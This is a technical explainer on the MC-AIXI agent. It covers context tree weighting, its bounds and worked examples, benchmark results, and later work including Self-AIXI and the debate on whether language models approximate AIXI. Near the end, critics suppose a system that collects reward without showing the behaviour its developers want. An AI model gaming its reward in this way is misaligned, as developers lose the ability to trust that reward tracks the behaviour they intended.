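The estimate is 1/2 with no data, 1/4 after a single 0, and 7/8 after three 1s and no 0s. It never reaches 0 or 1, so a single surprising bit cannot reduce a tree's weight to zero.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule when the unknown probability $\theta$ of a 1 has a prior density proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. The KT estimate is the average of $\theta$ after updating this density with the data, so it is itself a mixture over all possible values of $\theta$.

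Multiplying the estimates along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. For a 0 followed by a 1, this is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and a 1 followed by a 0 has the same probability. The probability depends only on the number of zeros and the number of ones, so the agent can store just these two counts for each leaf. Let $P_{KT}(a,b)$ denote the probability of any particular sequence with $a$ zeros and $b$ ones.

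Learning $\theta$ in this way works almost as well as knowing the best $\theta$ in advance. Willems and colleagues prove that $P_{KT}(a,b)$ is smaller than the probability under any fixed $\theta$, even the best one in hindsight, by a factor of at most $2\sqrt{a+b}$. For a leaf with 100 bits, the factor is at most 20. They point out that the older Laplace estimate, $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$, has no such guarantee for all values of $\theta$.

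### What a tree costs

AIXI gives a model the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program. The MC-AIXI agent gives a tree $M$ the weight $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$, where $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the length of a simple code for the tree's shape and $D$ is the maximum depth. The code has a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf, in the order reached by going through the tree from the root and taking the branch for 1 before the branch for 0. A leaf at depth $D$ has no symbol because it cannot split.

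If $D$ is 3, the three-leaf tree has the code 10100 and a prior weight of 1/32. If $D$ is 2, its two deepest leaves need no symbol, so the code shortens to 101 and the weight rises to 1/8. The weights of all trees up to depth $D$ add up to exactly 1. Splitting a leaf adds two bits to the code and divides the tree's weight by four, unless the new leaves lie at the maximum depth, in which case the code length and weight stay the same.

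Like AIXI, the agent prefers simple models, but it measures simplicity only by the size of a suffix tree. A short program can describe an environment that always repeats the bit from ten places back. A suffix tree has to branch on the nine bits in between before it reaches the one that matters, so it needs 1,024 leaves, and its code is 2,047 bits long if $D$ is greater than 10. The agent's prior therefore gives this rule far less weight than AIXI's does.

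### How one recursion averages over every tree

There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and 677 of depth at most 4. Each additional level roughly squares the number. With a maximum depth of 8 there are about $10^{45}$ trees, and with a maximum of 96, the setting for five of the agent's nine test problems, the number has about $10^{28}$ digits.

CTW handles all suffix trees up to depth $D$ with a single data structure, the context tree. This is a full binary tree of depth $D$ in which every node $n$, including internal nodes, stores the counts $a_n$ and $b_n$ of the zeros and ones that have followed its context. Cutting off branches of the context tree can produce any of these suffix trees. The probability that a suffix tree assigns to the data is the product of the $P_{KT}$ values at its leaves, which the context tree already contains.

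What remains is to add up the trees without listing them. Define the weighted probability $P_w^n$ as the sum, over all possible subtrees that start at node $n$, of the subtree's prior weight times the probability it gives to the bits that passed through $n$. These subtrees fall into two groups:

- One subtree stops at $n$. Its code is a single 0, so its weight is 1/2, and it gives the bits the probability $P_{KT}(a_n, b_n)$.
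- The others split at $n$. Their codes begin with a 1, which contributes a factor of 1/2, and continue with the code of one subtree on each side.

Any subtree on one side can go with any subtree on the other. The code lengths of the two add up, so their weights multiply, and their probabilities multiply as well. The sum over all pairs therefore factors into the sum over one side times the sum over the other, which is $P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$. This gives the recursion

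$$P_w^n = \begin{cases} P_{KT}(a_n, b_n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D \\ \tfrac{1}{2} P_{KT}(a_n, b_n) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a maximum depth of 4, for example, each side of the root has 26 possible subtrees, which makes 676 pairs. The recursion covers all the pairs by multiplying two numbers, and adds the tree that consists of the root alone. The same saving occurs at every node below. At the root, written $\epsilon$, the result is the exact mixture over all suffix trees:

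$$P_w^\epsilon = \sum_M 2^{-\Gamma_D(M)} \Pr(\text{data} \mid M)$$

A new bit changes the counts only at the nodes that match the current context. There is one such node at each depth, so CTW updates $D+1$ nodes, from the deepest up to the root, or 97 nodes when $D = 96$. Each update takes time proportional to $D$, whereas summing over the trees directly would take time on the order of $2^{2^D}$.

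### The history 1001, worked through

With a maximum depth of 2 and the history 1001, the first two bits, 10, serve only as context, so the data are the third bit, 0, and the fourth bit, 1. The tree counts the third bit, which follows 10, at the root, node 0 and node 01. It counts the fourth bit, which follows 00, at the root, node 0 and node 00.

| Node | Bits that followed | KT probability | Weighted probability |
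|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Root | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

At node 0, stopping contributes 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and splitting contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, for a total of 3/16. No data bit followed a 1, so node 1 and its children have the value 1. At the root, stopping contributes 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and splitting contributes 1/2 × 3/16 × 1 = 3/32, for a total of 5/32.

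Listing all five trees gives the same number:

| Leaves | Code | Prior weight | Probability of the data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 |
| 1, 0 | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 1, 01, 00 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| 11, 10, 0 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |

The products add up to 10/64, or 5/32.

CTW makes a prediction by dividing one such total by another. After the third bit alone, the root's value was 1/2, so the mixture gave the fourth bit a probability of 5/32 ÷ 1/2 = 5/16 of being a 1. This is the weighted average of the trees' predictions. Three of the trees, with a combined weight of 3/4, treat the contexts 10 and 00 as one. A single 0 had already occurred in that shared context, so these trees gave a 1 the probability 1/4. The other two trees had no data for the context 00 and gave a 1 the probability 1/2.

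Willems and colleagues also work through the seven-bit string from the beginning of this section, with a maximum depth of 3. The mixture gives it a probability of 95/32768, or about 0.0029, while the true tree with its true probabilities gives it 0.0060. Not knowing the tree or its three probabilities therefore lowers the string's probability by a factor of about 2, which adds about one bit to its compressed length. The guaranteed limit on this increase is nearly 10 bits, of which 5 are for the shape of the tree.

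The mixture never does worse than a method that picks the best tree, transmits its code, and then encodes the data with that tree's KT estimates. This is because the mixture's sum includes that tree's term, and none of the other terms is negative.

The recursion also works with other priors. Kontoyiannis replaces the two factors of 1/2 with $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, so a designer can make large trees more or less probable under the prior. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) develops exact recursive algorithms for priors that assign a weight to each node. *bacontrees* (2026), an R package, also uses node weights and recovers the original CTW probability with a weight of 1/2 for nodes at the maximum depth and 1/4 for all others.

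### Actions as context

CTW predicts a sequence of bits, but an agent's history also contains its own actions. Veness and colleagues encode each action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits and string them together. CTW adds the action's bits to the context but doesn't predict or count them. It then predicts and counts the observation and reward bits one at a time.

Actions determine which leaf makes the prediction, while only percepts affect the estimates and the weights of the trees. If CTW also predicted the actions, a tree could gain weight by predicting the agent's habits, which aren't evidence about the environment. The planner also needs probabilities conditional on actions, because it must compare actions the agent may never take.

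The maximum depth is measured in bits, so how many cycles the agent can look back depends on how many bits encode each cycle. In the 1d-maze, a cycle takes 3 bits, and a depth of 32 covers more than 10 cycles. In Pac-Man, a cycle takes 26 bits, and a depth of 96 covers fewer than 4.

### One tree for each percept bit

A single context tree can confuse observation bits with reward bits. In the 1d-maze, the last bit before an observation is an action, and the last bit before a reward is an observation. A node for "the last bit was 1" mixes the two cases, and separating them requires a longer context. Treating each percept as a single symbol would avoid this, but Pac-Man would then have $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, symbols, and the model could not use similarities between them.

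The MC-AIXI agent therefore uses a factored form of CTW, with one context tree for each of the $k$ bits in a percept. It uses 24 trees for Pac-Man, which has 16 observation bits and 8 reward bits, and 2 for the 1d-maze. The tree for bit $i$ can also use the $i-1$ bits before it in the same percept. Its maximum depth is $D_i = D + i - 1$, so every tree covers the same $D$ bits of history before the percept. In Pac-Man, for instance, the trees for the reward bits can use the whole current observation.

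A complete model now consists of $k$ suffix trees $M_1, \ldots, M_k$, and its code length is the sum of theirs. The mixture over all combinations factors once more:

$$\Upsilon(x_1 \ldots x_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Big( \sum_{M_i} 2^{-\Gamma_{D_i}(M_i)} \Pr(\text{bit } i \text{ of each percept} \mid M_i, \text{its context}) \Big)$$

Each factor is an ordinary CTW mixture, so the agent can run the $k$ trees side by side. For Pac-Man this means updating about 2,600 nodes per cycle, however long the agent has been running. In the experiments, the factored version performed at least as well as an earlier version with a single tree, and on some problems slightly better. One drawback is that the trees share nothing, so if the same regularity affects several percept bits, each tree has to learn it separately.

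### The agent's equation beside AIXI's

With this mixture in place of the sum over programs, and with exact planning, the agent would choose the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} \big[ r_t + \cdots + r_n \big] \sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)} \Pr(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid M, a_1 \ldots a_n)$$

where $M$ stands for a full set of $k$ trees and $\Gamma(M)$ for their total code length. AIXI, in its form with probabilistic models, chooses

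$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} \big[ r_t + \cdots + r_n \big] \sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)} \rho(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_n)$$

The formulas for AIXI and its context-tree approximation differ only in the last sum, where context trees replace programs. Both sums give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Context tree weighting (CTW) computes its sum exactly, so learning involves no approximation beyond the choice of model class. All the sampling error comes from planning.

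But AIXI's list contains every computable environment, while the agent's contains only trees with a bounded memory. No such tree can represent a door that opens on every hundredth attempt, because that requires counting. Nor can it represent a key that the agent picked up long ago, unless the last $D$ bits still show that the agent has it. Later researchers have tried richer inputs. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), for instance, runs CTW on bits that describe the history in terms of logical statements.

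### How fast the predictions improve

An environment is $n$-Markov if the next percept depends only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles, and it is stationary if this dependence never changes. A set of fixed suffix trees can represent any stationary $n$-Markov environment if $D$ is large enough to cover the $n$ cycles.

The general mixture bound limits the total prediction error to the cost of a model's prior weight plus its divergence from the truth. AIXI's total stays below a constant because the true environment is itself on the list. The agent's list never contains the exact environment, since every tree on it keeps adjusting its KT estimates. Veness and colleagues therefore bound how far the right trees, with KT estimates at their leaves, diverge from the true environment. If the true tree for bit $i$ has $\ell_i$ leaves, the total expected squared error over $t$ cycles is at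 most

$$\ln 2 \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \Gamma_{D_i}(M_i) + \ell_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{t}{\ell_i} + 1 \Big) \Big]$$

once $t$ is at least as large as each $\ell_i$. The first term is the cost of not knowing the shape of the trees, and it stays fixed. The second is the cost of not knowing the probabilities at the leaves, and it grows with the logarithm of time. The total error is thus $O(\log t)$, and the average error per cycle shrinks as $O(\log t / t)$.

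For a single percept bit and the three-leaf tree with its 5-bit code, the bound is about 14 after 1,000 cycles and about 25 after a million. The average squared error per cycle is therefore at most about 0.014 and 0.000025, respectively. A tree with a thousand leaves would take far longer to learn, because each leaf has its own probability to estimate.

For prediction without actions, no other method could do much better on this class. Kontoyiannis shows that an extra loss of half a logarithm per unknown probability is the lowest possible for nearly all parameter values. He also proves that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities and that the smallest correct tree eventually receives almost all the weight. These results assume that the data come from a suffix tree of depth at most $D$ and that every context in the tree keeps recurring.

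### From good predictions to good actions

Veness and colleagues prove a similar bound for values, where the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect within the horizon. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. For any fixed policy, the squared difference between its value under the mixture and its true value, added up over the agent's life of $b$ cycles, is at most

$$2H^3 r_{max}^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \Gamma_{D_i}(M_i) + \ell_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{b}{\ell_i} + 1 \Big) \Big]$$

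for lives of at least $\ell_i$ cycles, where $H$ is the longest planning horizon and $r_{max}$ is the largest reward. This also grows only logarithmically, but the factor in front can be large. With a horizon of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 2,000. For the three-leaf tree, the bound then allows a typical error of about 6 in a value that cannot exceed 10 over the first 1,000 cycles. Over a million cycles, the typical error is at most 0.27.

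This bound, like the one on prediction errors, covers only the histories that the policy produces, so the agent may remain wrong about alternatives it never tries.

To show that an agent eventually acts well, Veness and colleagues must also assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy encounters every possible stretch of $n$ cycles infinitely often. The agent can then recover from any mistake. Without such a condition, it may stop exploring too early, as AIXI can. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

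Veness and colleagues prove that an agent is self-optimising if it plans exactly, using a mixture over a countable list of stationary, ergodic $n$-Markov environments. A self-optimising agent's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best possible if its life is long enough. Their proof relies on Hutter's earlier theorem, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that if any self-optimising policy exists for a list of environments, the agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture is also self-optimising.

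So it is enough to find one policy that works, even a crude one. An agent with a life of $m$ cycles can act at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ cycles, estimate the environment from the results, and then follow the best plan for that estimate. If $m$ is a million, the random phase lasts about 10,000 cycles, or 1% of the total. The shortfall in average reward shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$.

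Veness and colleagues use this theorem to argue that their agent is self-optimising, but they admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem needs a countable list of environments, and the agent's mixture is uncountable because each KT estimate averages over every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1. They say that one could replace each KT estimate with a mixture over a fine grid of values, which would behave almost identically and make the list countable. A computer stores numbers with limited precision anyway, so they regard the program as an approximation of such a grid.

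This reply is plausible. Hutter had stated without proof that most of his results should carry over to continuous families under mild conditions. A similar question remained open for Thompson sampling, because *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves its result for countable classes and leaves uncountable ones to future research.

The difference between the theorem's agent and the one Veness and colleagues built matters more in practice. The theorem's agent plans exactly and always looks ahead to the end of its life, whereas the real agent relies on short, sampled plans and forced exploration. The prediction bound still applies to the real agent because it holds for any sequence of actions. Nobody has proved that the real agent's rewards approach the optimum, so the evidence for that comes from experiments.

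## How well did the agent perform, and what limits it?

With enough experience and search time, the MC-AIXI agent played close to optimally on eight small test problems and learned to play a restricted version of Pac-Man reasonably well. But it needed a great deal of experience for some of the problems. Veness and colleagues published these results in a journal in 2011. Until then, it was unclear whether the theory of AIXI could lead to a practical program.

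### Eight small problems

The agent started each problem without knowing the rules, and in most of them it could see only part of the situation. Besides the 1d-maze, Tiger and Extended Tiger, there were five others:

- **Cheese maze.** A mouse looks for cheese worth 10. It sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls, so several places look the same. A step costs 1 and bumping into a wall costs 10.
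- **4 × 4 grid.** The bottom right corner pays 1 and sends the agent to a random other cell. Every observation is the same, so the agent has to work out where it might be from the moves it has tried.
- **Tic-tac-toe.** The opponent moves at random. A win pays 2 and a draw 1, a loss costs 2, and an illegal move costs 3.
- **Biased rock-paper-scissors.** The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again.
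- **Kuhn poker.** This is a betting game with three cards. The opponent follows a Nash equilibrium strategy, which limits the agent to an average of 1/18 per round however well it plays.

The agent explored while it built its model. At various points, Veness and colleagues switched exploration off, let the agent play for 5,000 cycles and recorded its average reward. The scores therefore measure how well the agent could play with what it had learned, but not how much reward it gave up while learning.

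Some of the agent's scores are easy to compare with a limit on what any player could average. In rock-paper-scissors, the best plan is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which takes three rounds on average, and then play paper for a certain win. The scissors rounds average zero points, so this plan earns one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per cycle, which is what the agent scored. In tic-tac-toe, a win takes at least three moves, so nobody can average more than 0.67, and the agent scored 0.60.

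The resources behind near-optimal scores varied widely:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
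| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

These times were measured on an eight-core workstation. At 10.6 seconds per action, one evaluation of 5,000 cycles in Tiger takes almost 15 hours. Kuhn poker needs hardly any search, because the agent makes only one decision per round, but the agent took five million cycles to learn it. A likely reason is that the agent wins or loses at least one chip each round, so it takes many rounds to distinguish differences of a few hundredths of a chip from luck. A person could be taught the rules of any of these games in minutes, whereas the agent has to learn them from experience.

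### Two older learners for comparison

Veness and colleagues ran two other general-purpose learners on the same problems. U-Tree, from 1996, also sorts histories with a suffix tree, but it treats each leaf as a state with its own estimated value and picks the action with the best value. It splits a leaf only when a statistical test finds that the histories in it lead to different future rewards. Active-LZ, from 2010, also stores value estimates in a tree, which it builds in the manner of Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files.

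The MC-AIXI agent matched or beat both Active-LZ and U-Tree on every problem in the comparison. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly. It must also go through every possible percept in each cycle, which ruled out tic-tac-toe with its 18 observation bits. U-Tree did well on most problems, and its small number of states can make learning fast because it has fewer numbers to estimate. But its statistical tests took so long that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days, and it can settle permanently on a poor set of states.

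U-Tree and Active-LZ have the practical advantage of looking up a stored value to choose an action, whereas the MC-AIXI agent has to search before every action. The comparison also depends on how well Veness and colleagues implemented both algorithms. No public version of U-Tree existed, so they wrote their own and tuned it for each problem.

### Pac-Man

The ninth problem was much larger, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. Pac-Man moves through a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, which chase him for a while when he comes within five steps. The agent receives only a 16-bit observation, which covers the walls around it (4 bits), ghosts in direct line of sight (4), food in direct line of sight (4), the smell of food within two, three or four steps (3), and whether a power pill is active (1). It gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each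 move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught.

Average reward rose with more experience and with more simulations per action. Nobody knows the best possible score, so Veness and colleagues also watched the agent play. It had learned to avoid walls, find food from its limited senses and run away from ghosts. It had not learned to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby.

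Both failures may have simple explanations. The published list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost, so the agent had little reason to hunt ghosts. In an empty corridor, the nearest food can be more than four steps away, beyond both the agent's sense of smell and its planning horizon, so every direction looks equally unpromising.

### Settings chosen by hand

Veness and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for all nine problems but chose the context depth, planning horizon and exploration schedule separately for each one. The table converts the context depth from bits to cycles and gives the time it takes for the share of random actions to halve.

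| Problem | Context depth in bits | Cycles covered | Horizon | Cycles until exploration halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 32 | 10.7 | 10 | 69 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8.7 | 8 | 6,900 |
| Tiger | 96 | 8.7 | 5 | 6,900 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7.4 | 4 | 69,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 12 | 6,900 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 2.6 | 9 | 690,000 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5.3 | 4 | 69,000 |
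| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5.3 | 2 | 6,900 |
| Pac-Man | 96 | 3.7 | 4 | 69,000 |

The agent learned the rules by itself, but people chose how far back it looked (the depth) and how far ahead (the horizon). "A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" describes both settings as compromises between ability and computing time, but someone who knows the game can make that compromise far better than someone who doesn't. A horizon of 2 is enough for Kuhn poker because a round contains one decision, and a memory of under three cycles is enough for tic-tac-toe because the board shows everything that matters. People also designed the observations, such as the smell of food in Pac-Man.

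The exploration schedules vary most, by a factor of 10,000. In tic-tac-toe, the agent was still choosing 61% of its actions at random after 500,000 cycles of learning.

### Two limits that the designers named

The first of the two main limitations that Veness and colleagues named is the model class. The agent does badly if no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and if only a very large tree does, it needs a prohibitive amount of experience. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, about a hundred times the largest context depth in the experiments. A tree also cannot represent that a shape stays the same when it moves one pixel to the left, so the agent would have to learn the shape separately at each position. Some later researchers replaced the trees with program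 code.

The second limitation is exploration. The agent explores by acting randomly, because searching far enough ahead to make this unnecessary would be computationally intractable. Random actions were good enough for the test problems, but Veness and colleagues expected harder ones to need something better. More computing power would not remove every difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses the "dogmatic prior", under which even exact AIXI strongly believes that any departure from some fixed behaviour will bring zero reward forever. AIXI therefore keeps to that behaviour and never finds out that the belief is false.

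The agent would also adapt slowly if the rules of its environment changed, a limit the test problems could not reveal because their rules stayed fixed. Its trees count old and new evidence equally. If a context has preceded a 1 a thousand times and never a 0, it takes a thousand 0s in a row to bring the estimated probability of a 1 down to one half. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent much smaller than its world should never stop adapting, and note that earlier work on universal AI did not consider learning with limited capacity.

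### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning them

Search before every action is expensive, and the agent throws most of the result away. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, shifts much of this work from planning to learning. It has AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. The second mixture predicts the agent's own actions, and its weights depend on how well each policy has predicted them so far. The agent then chooses

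$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and from then on behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every future cycle, whereas this one has a maximum only for the current action.

This plan depends on the predicted behaviour improving. The chosen action is always at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and it becomes data for $\zeta$. The next prediction therefore includes the improvement, and choosing the best action again improves on that prediction.

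Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's. Their proof requires the mixture of policies to include the agent's own, and it relies on a technical condition that they considered plausible but did not prove. Kim and Lee later proved a similar result without that condition, for a version that keeps taking occasional random actions.

Catt and colleagues also tested the idea on five of the 2011 problems. Their program still used tree search with 500 simulations, but it chose rollout actions using a context-tree mixture that had learned from the agent's own choices, whereas the original agent chooses them at random. This makes the test closer to the learned rollout policy that Veness and colleagues tried in 2010 than to the full theory. The figures are average rewards over the last 2,000 of 10,000 cycles.

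| Problem | MC-AIXI | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the last two games. (The poker scores must be on a shifted scale, since 1/18 is the maximum on the original one.) The gains in the other three games are large, but each comes from a single run, and the exploration schedule put the original agent at a disadvantage. The probability of a random action started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.1% per cycle, which adds up to about 200 random actions. With the 2011 settings for the 4 × 4 grid, the agent would have taken about 5,700 in the same time. Self-prediction clearly helps an agent that explores very little, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help one that explores with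 the 2011 settings.

The most recent approximation in this line, Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW, doesn't search. It is a practical version of their model-free agent and uses context trees to predict its own future reward for each action. They compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each, and AIQI-CTW earned more in all three for the same computing time. Because it doesn't plan, it could complete 100,000 cycles, while they stopped MC-AIXI after 10,000. They also cut MC-AIXI's search on the grid from 500 simulations to 40 to keep the running time manageable, and they acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with far more computation. The result therefore concerns efficiency on a small computing budget. The scale of these experiments has also changed little, since the test problems of 2026 were a subset of those of 2011.

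### Neural networks trained on random programs

Other researchers have tried to recover the generality lost with context trees by using a neural network instead. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Solomonoff's mixture over all programs. A universal machine fed random bits produces outputs with the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior assigns them, so a network that learns to predict many such outputs learns to predict as the mixture would. The network doesn't have to list the programs or compute their weights.

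Training neural networks on the output of random programs provably converges to Solomonoff's predictor, given unlimited data, computing time and network capacity. In practice, all three had to be limited. The experiments used random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, stopped each after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. The networks were trained on 64 million sequences.

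One of their experiments allows a direct comparison with the MC-AIXI agent's learning method, context tree weighting (CTW). They trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which CTW is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, made almost the same predictions as CTW. A network can thus learn to do what CTW's recursion does, at least for sequences of the length it was trained on. On sequences four times as long, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, did best. CTW doesn't have this problem because its recursion is the same at any length.

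The evidence for generality is weaker. Transformers that were trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. These networks only predict, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) reports two follow-ups from 2026. One trains the generator of random programs alongside the network. The other trains a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that compresses the data best.

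### Do language models approximate AIXI?

If training on random programs leads towards Solomonoff's predictor, training on a large part of the internet might too. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples could be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. They add that human text has an advantage over random programs because it resembles the tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues also regard training on internet text as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources.

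Some arguments for this view prove little. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a language model as a particular Turing machine because the model's output is fully determined once the random numbers are fixed. That is true of every predictor that runs on a computer, including CTW, so it doesn't show that the model behaves like an average over programs that gives short ones more weight.

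Ebtekar and colleagues gather evidence that large neural networks might favor short programs. For example, a disproportionate share of a large network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random setting that fits the data is likely to compute a simple function. They call the evidence preliminary. A narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and it isn't known whether the preference covers all short programs or how it affects networks trained by practical methods.

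They also propose a way to deal with an old problem, that program length depends on the choice of universal machine. They give the machine access to all the information the learner already has, so a program that uses a long text or a trained network can still be short if it can look them up. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction on such a machine by at most the amount of additional information about the data in the predictor's code, plus a constant. This helps explain why language models look so much more capable than the MC-AIXI agent, which started each game with no earlier experience.

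*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. In Shannon's information theory, compression exploits how often patterns occur, while Solomonoff's method searches for programs that generate the data. For example, the digits of π look random by any frequency count, but a short program can generate them.

In 2026, researchers at AIXI Labs, the AI safety organisation where Ebtekar works, went further and called language models the best known approximation of AIXI, which is an agent and not just a predictor. They also expect agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons to become more like AIXI as they become more capable, but accept that this still needs a rigorous argument.

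Critics reply that AIXI solves the wrong problem. It is designed for history-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its whole future. Developers of advanced AI instead use reward as a signal for the behaviour they want, mostly in short training episodes after the model has learned from text. A system that collected the reward without showing that behaviour would succeed by AIXI's standard but fail by theirs. On this view, a system could get much better at what its developers want without getting closer to AIXI.

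There is at least some evidence for the claim about prediction, which this criticism doesn't affect. The claim about agency has much less support. The definition of a language model has no counterpart to expectimax, and Genewein and colleagues note that following AIXI would mean adding explicit planning to the predictor. They leave open how far today's agent software does this, and whether models learn to plan implicitly when fine-tuned with rewards. They also concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that practical, scalable algorithms derived from it remain "elusive".

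## What can a person read in the world model the agent has learned?

A world model is inspectable if a person can work out from its stored form what it predicts and why. The MC-AIXI agent's model looks promising in this respect because it consists of the counts of zeros and ones at the nodes of the context trees. Everything else, including the weights of the suffix trees in the mixture, follows from these counts by fixed formulas. Anyone with a copy of the counts can trace a prediction back to the experience behind it, but working out what the agent has learned in general is much harder.

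### What the agent stores

A context tree gets a new node when a context occurs for the first time. In Pac-Man, the agent updates about 2,600 nodes per cycle across its 24 trees, so the trees could contain up to 260 million nodes after 100,000 cycles. The real number is lower because contexts recur, but it is probably still far too large for anyone to read the trees in full.

Counts are more informative than probabilities alone because they show how much evidence there is for each estimate. The KT estimate is 1/2 for a context that 500 zeros and 500 ones have followed, and it is also 1/2 for a context that has never occurred. An inspector can use the counts to tell whether an estimate of 1/2 comes from balanced data or from no data.

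### Tracing one prediction

The mixture contains so many suffix trees that explaining even one prediction might seem hopeless. But for a given history, a tree's prediction depends only on which leaf the history leads to, and there are just $D+1$ candidates, one at each depth. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees*, use this to write the mixture's prediction as an average of $D+1$ estimates. For bits, it is

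$$\Pr(\text{next bit is } 1) = \sum_{i=0}^{D} \gamma_i \, \frac{b_i + 1/2}{a_i + b_i + 1}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the counts of zeros and ones at the node for the last $i$ bits. The weight $\gamma_i$ is the combined posterior probability of all trees that use exactly the last $i$ bits for this history.

The weights come from numbers that CTW has already computed. Among the trees that reach a node, the posterior probability of stopping there is $\tfrac{1}{2}P_{KT}$ divided by the node's weighted probability $P_w$. In the earlier example with the history 1001 and a maximum depth of 2, this is 1/16 ÷ 5/32 = 0.4 at the root and 1/16 ÷ 3/16 = 1/3 at node 0. With these counts, the prediction after a history ending in 00 breaks down as follows:

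| Bits used | Zeros and ones counted | Estimate for a 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| The last one | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |
| The last two | 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |

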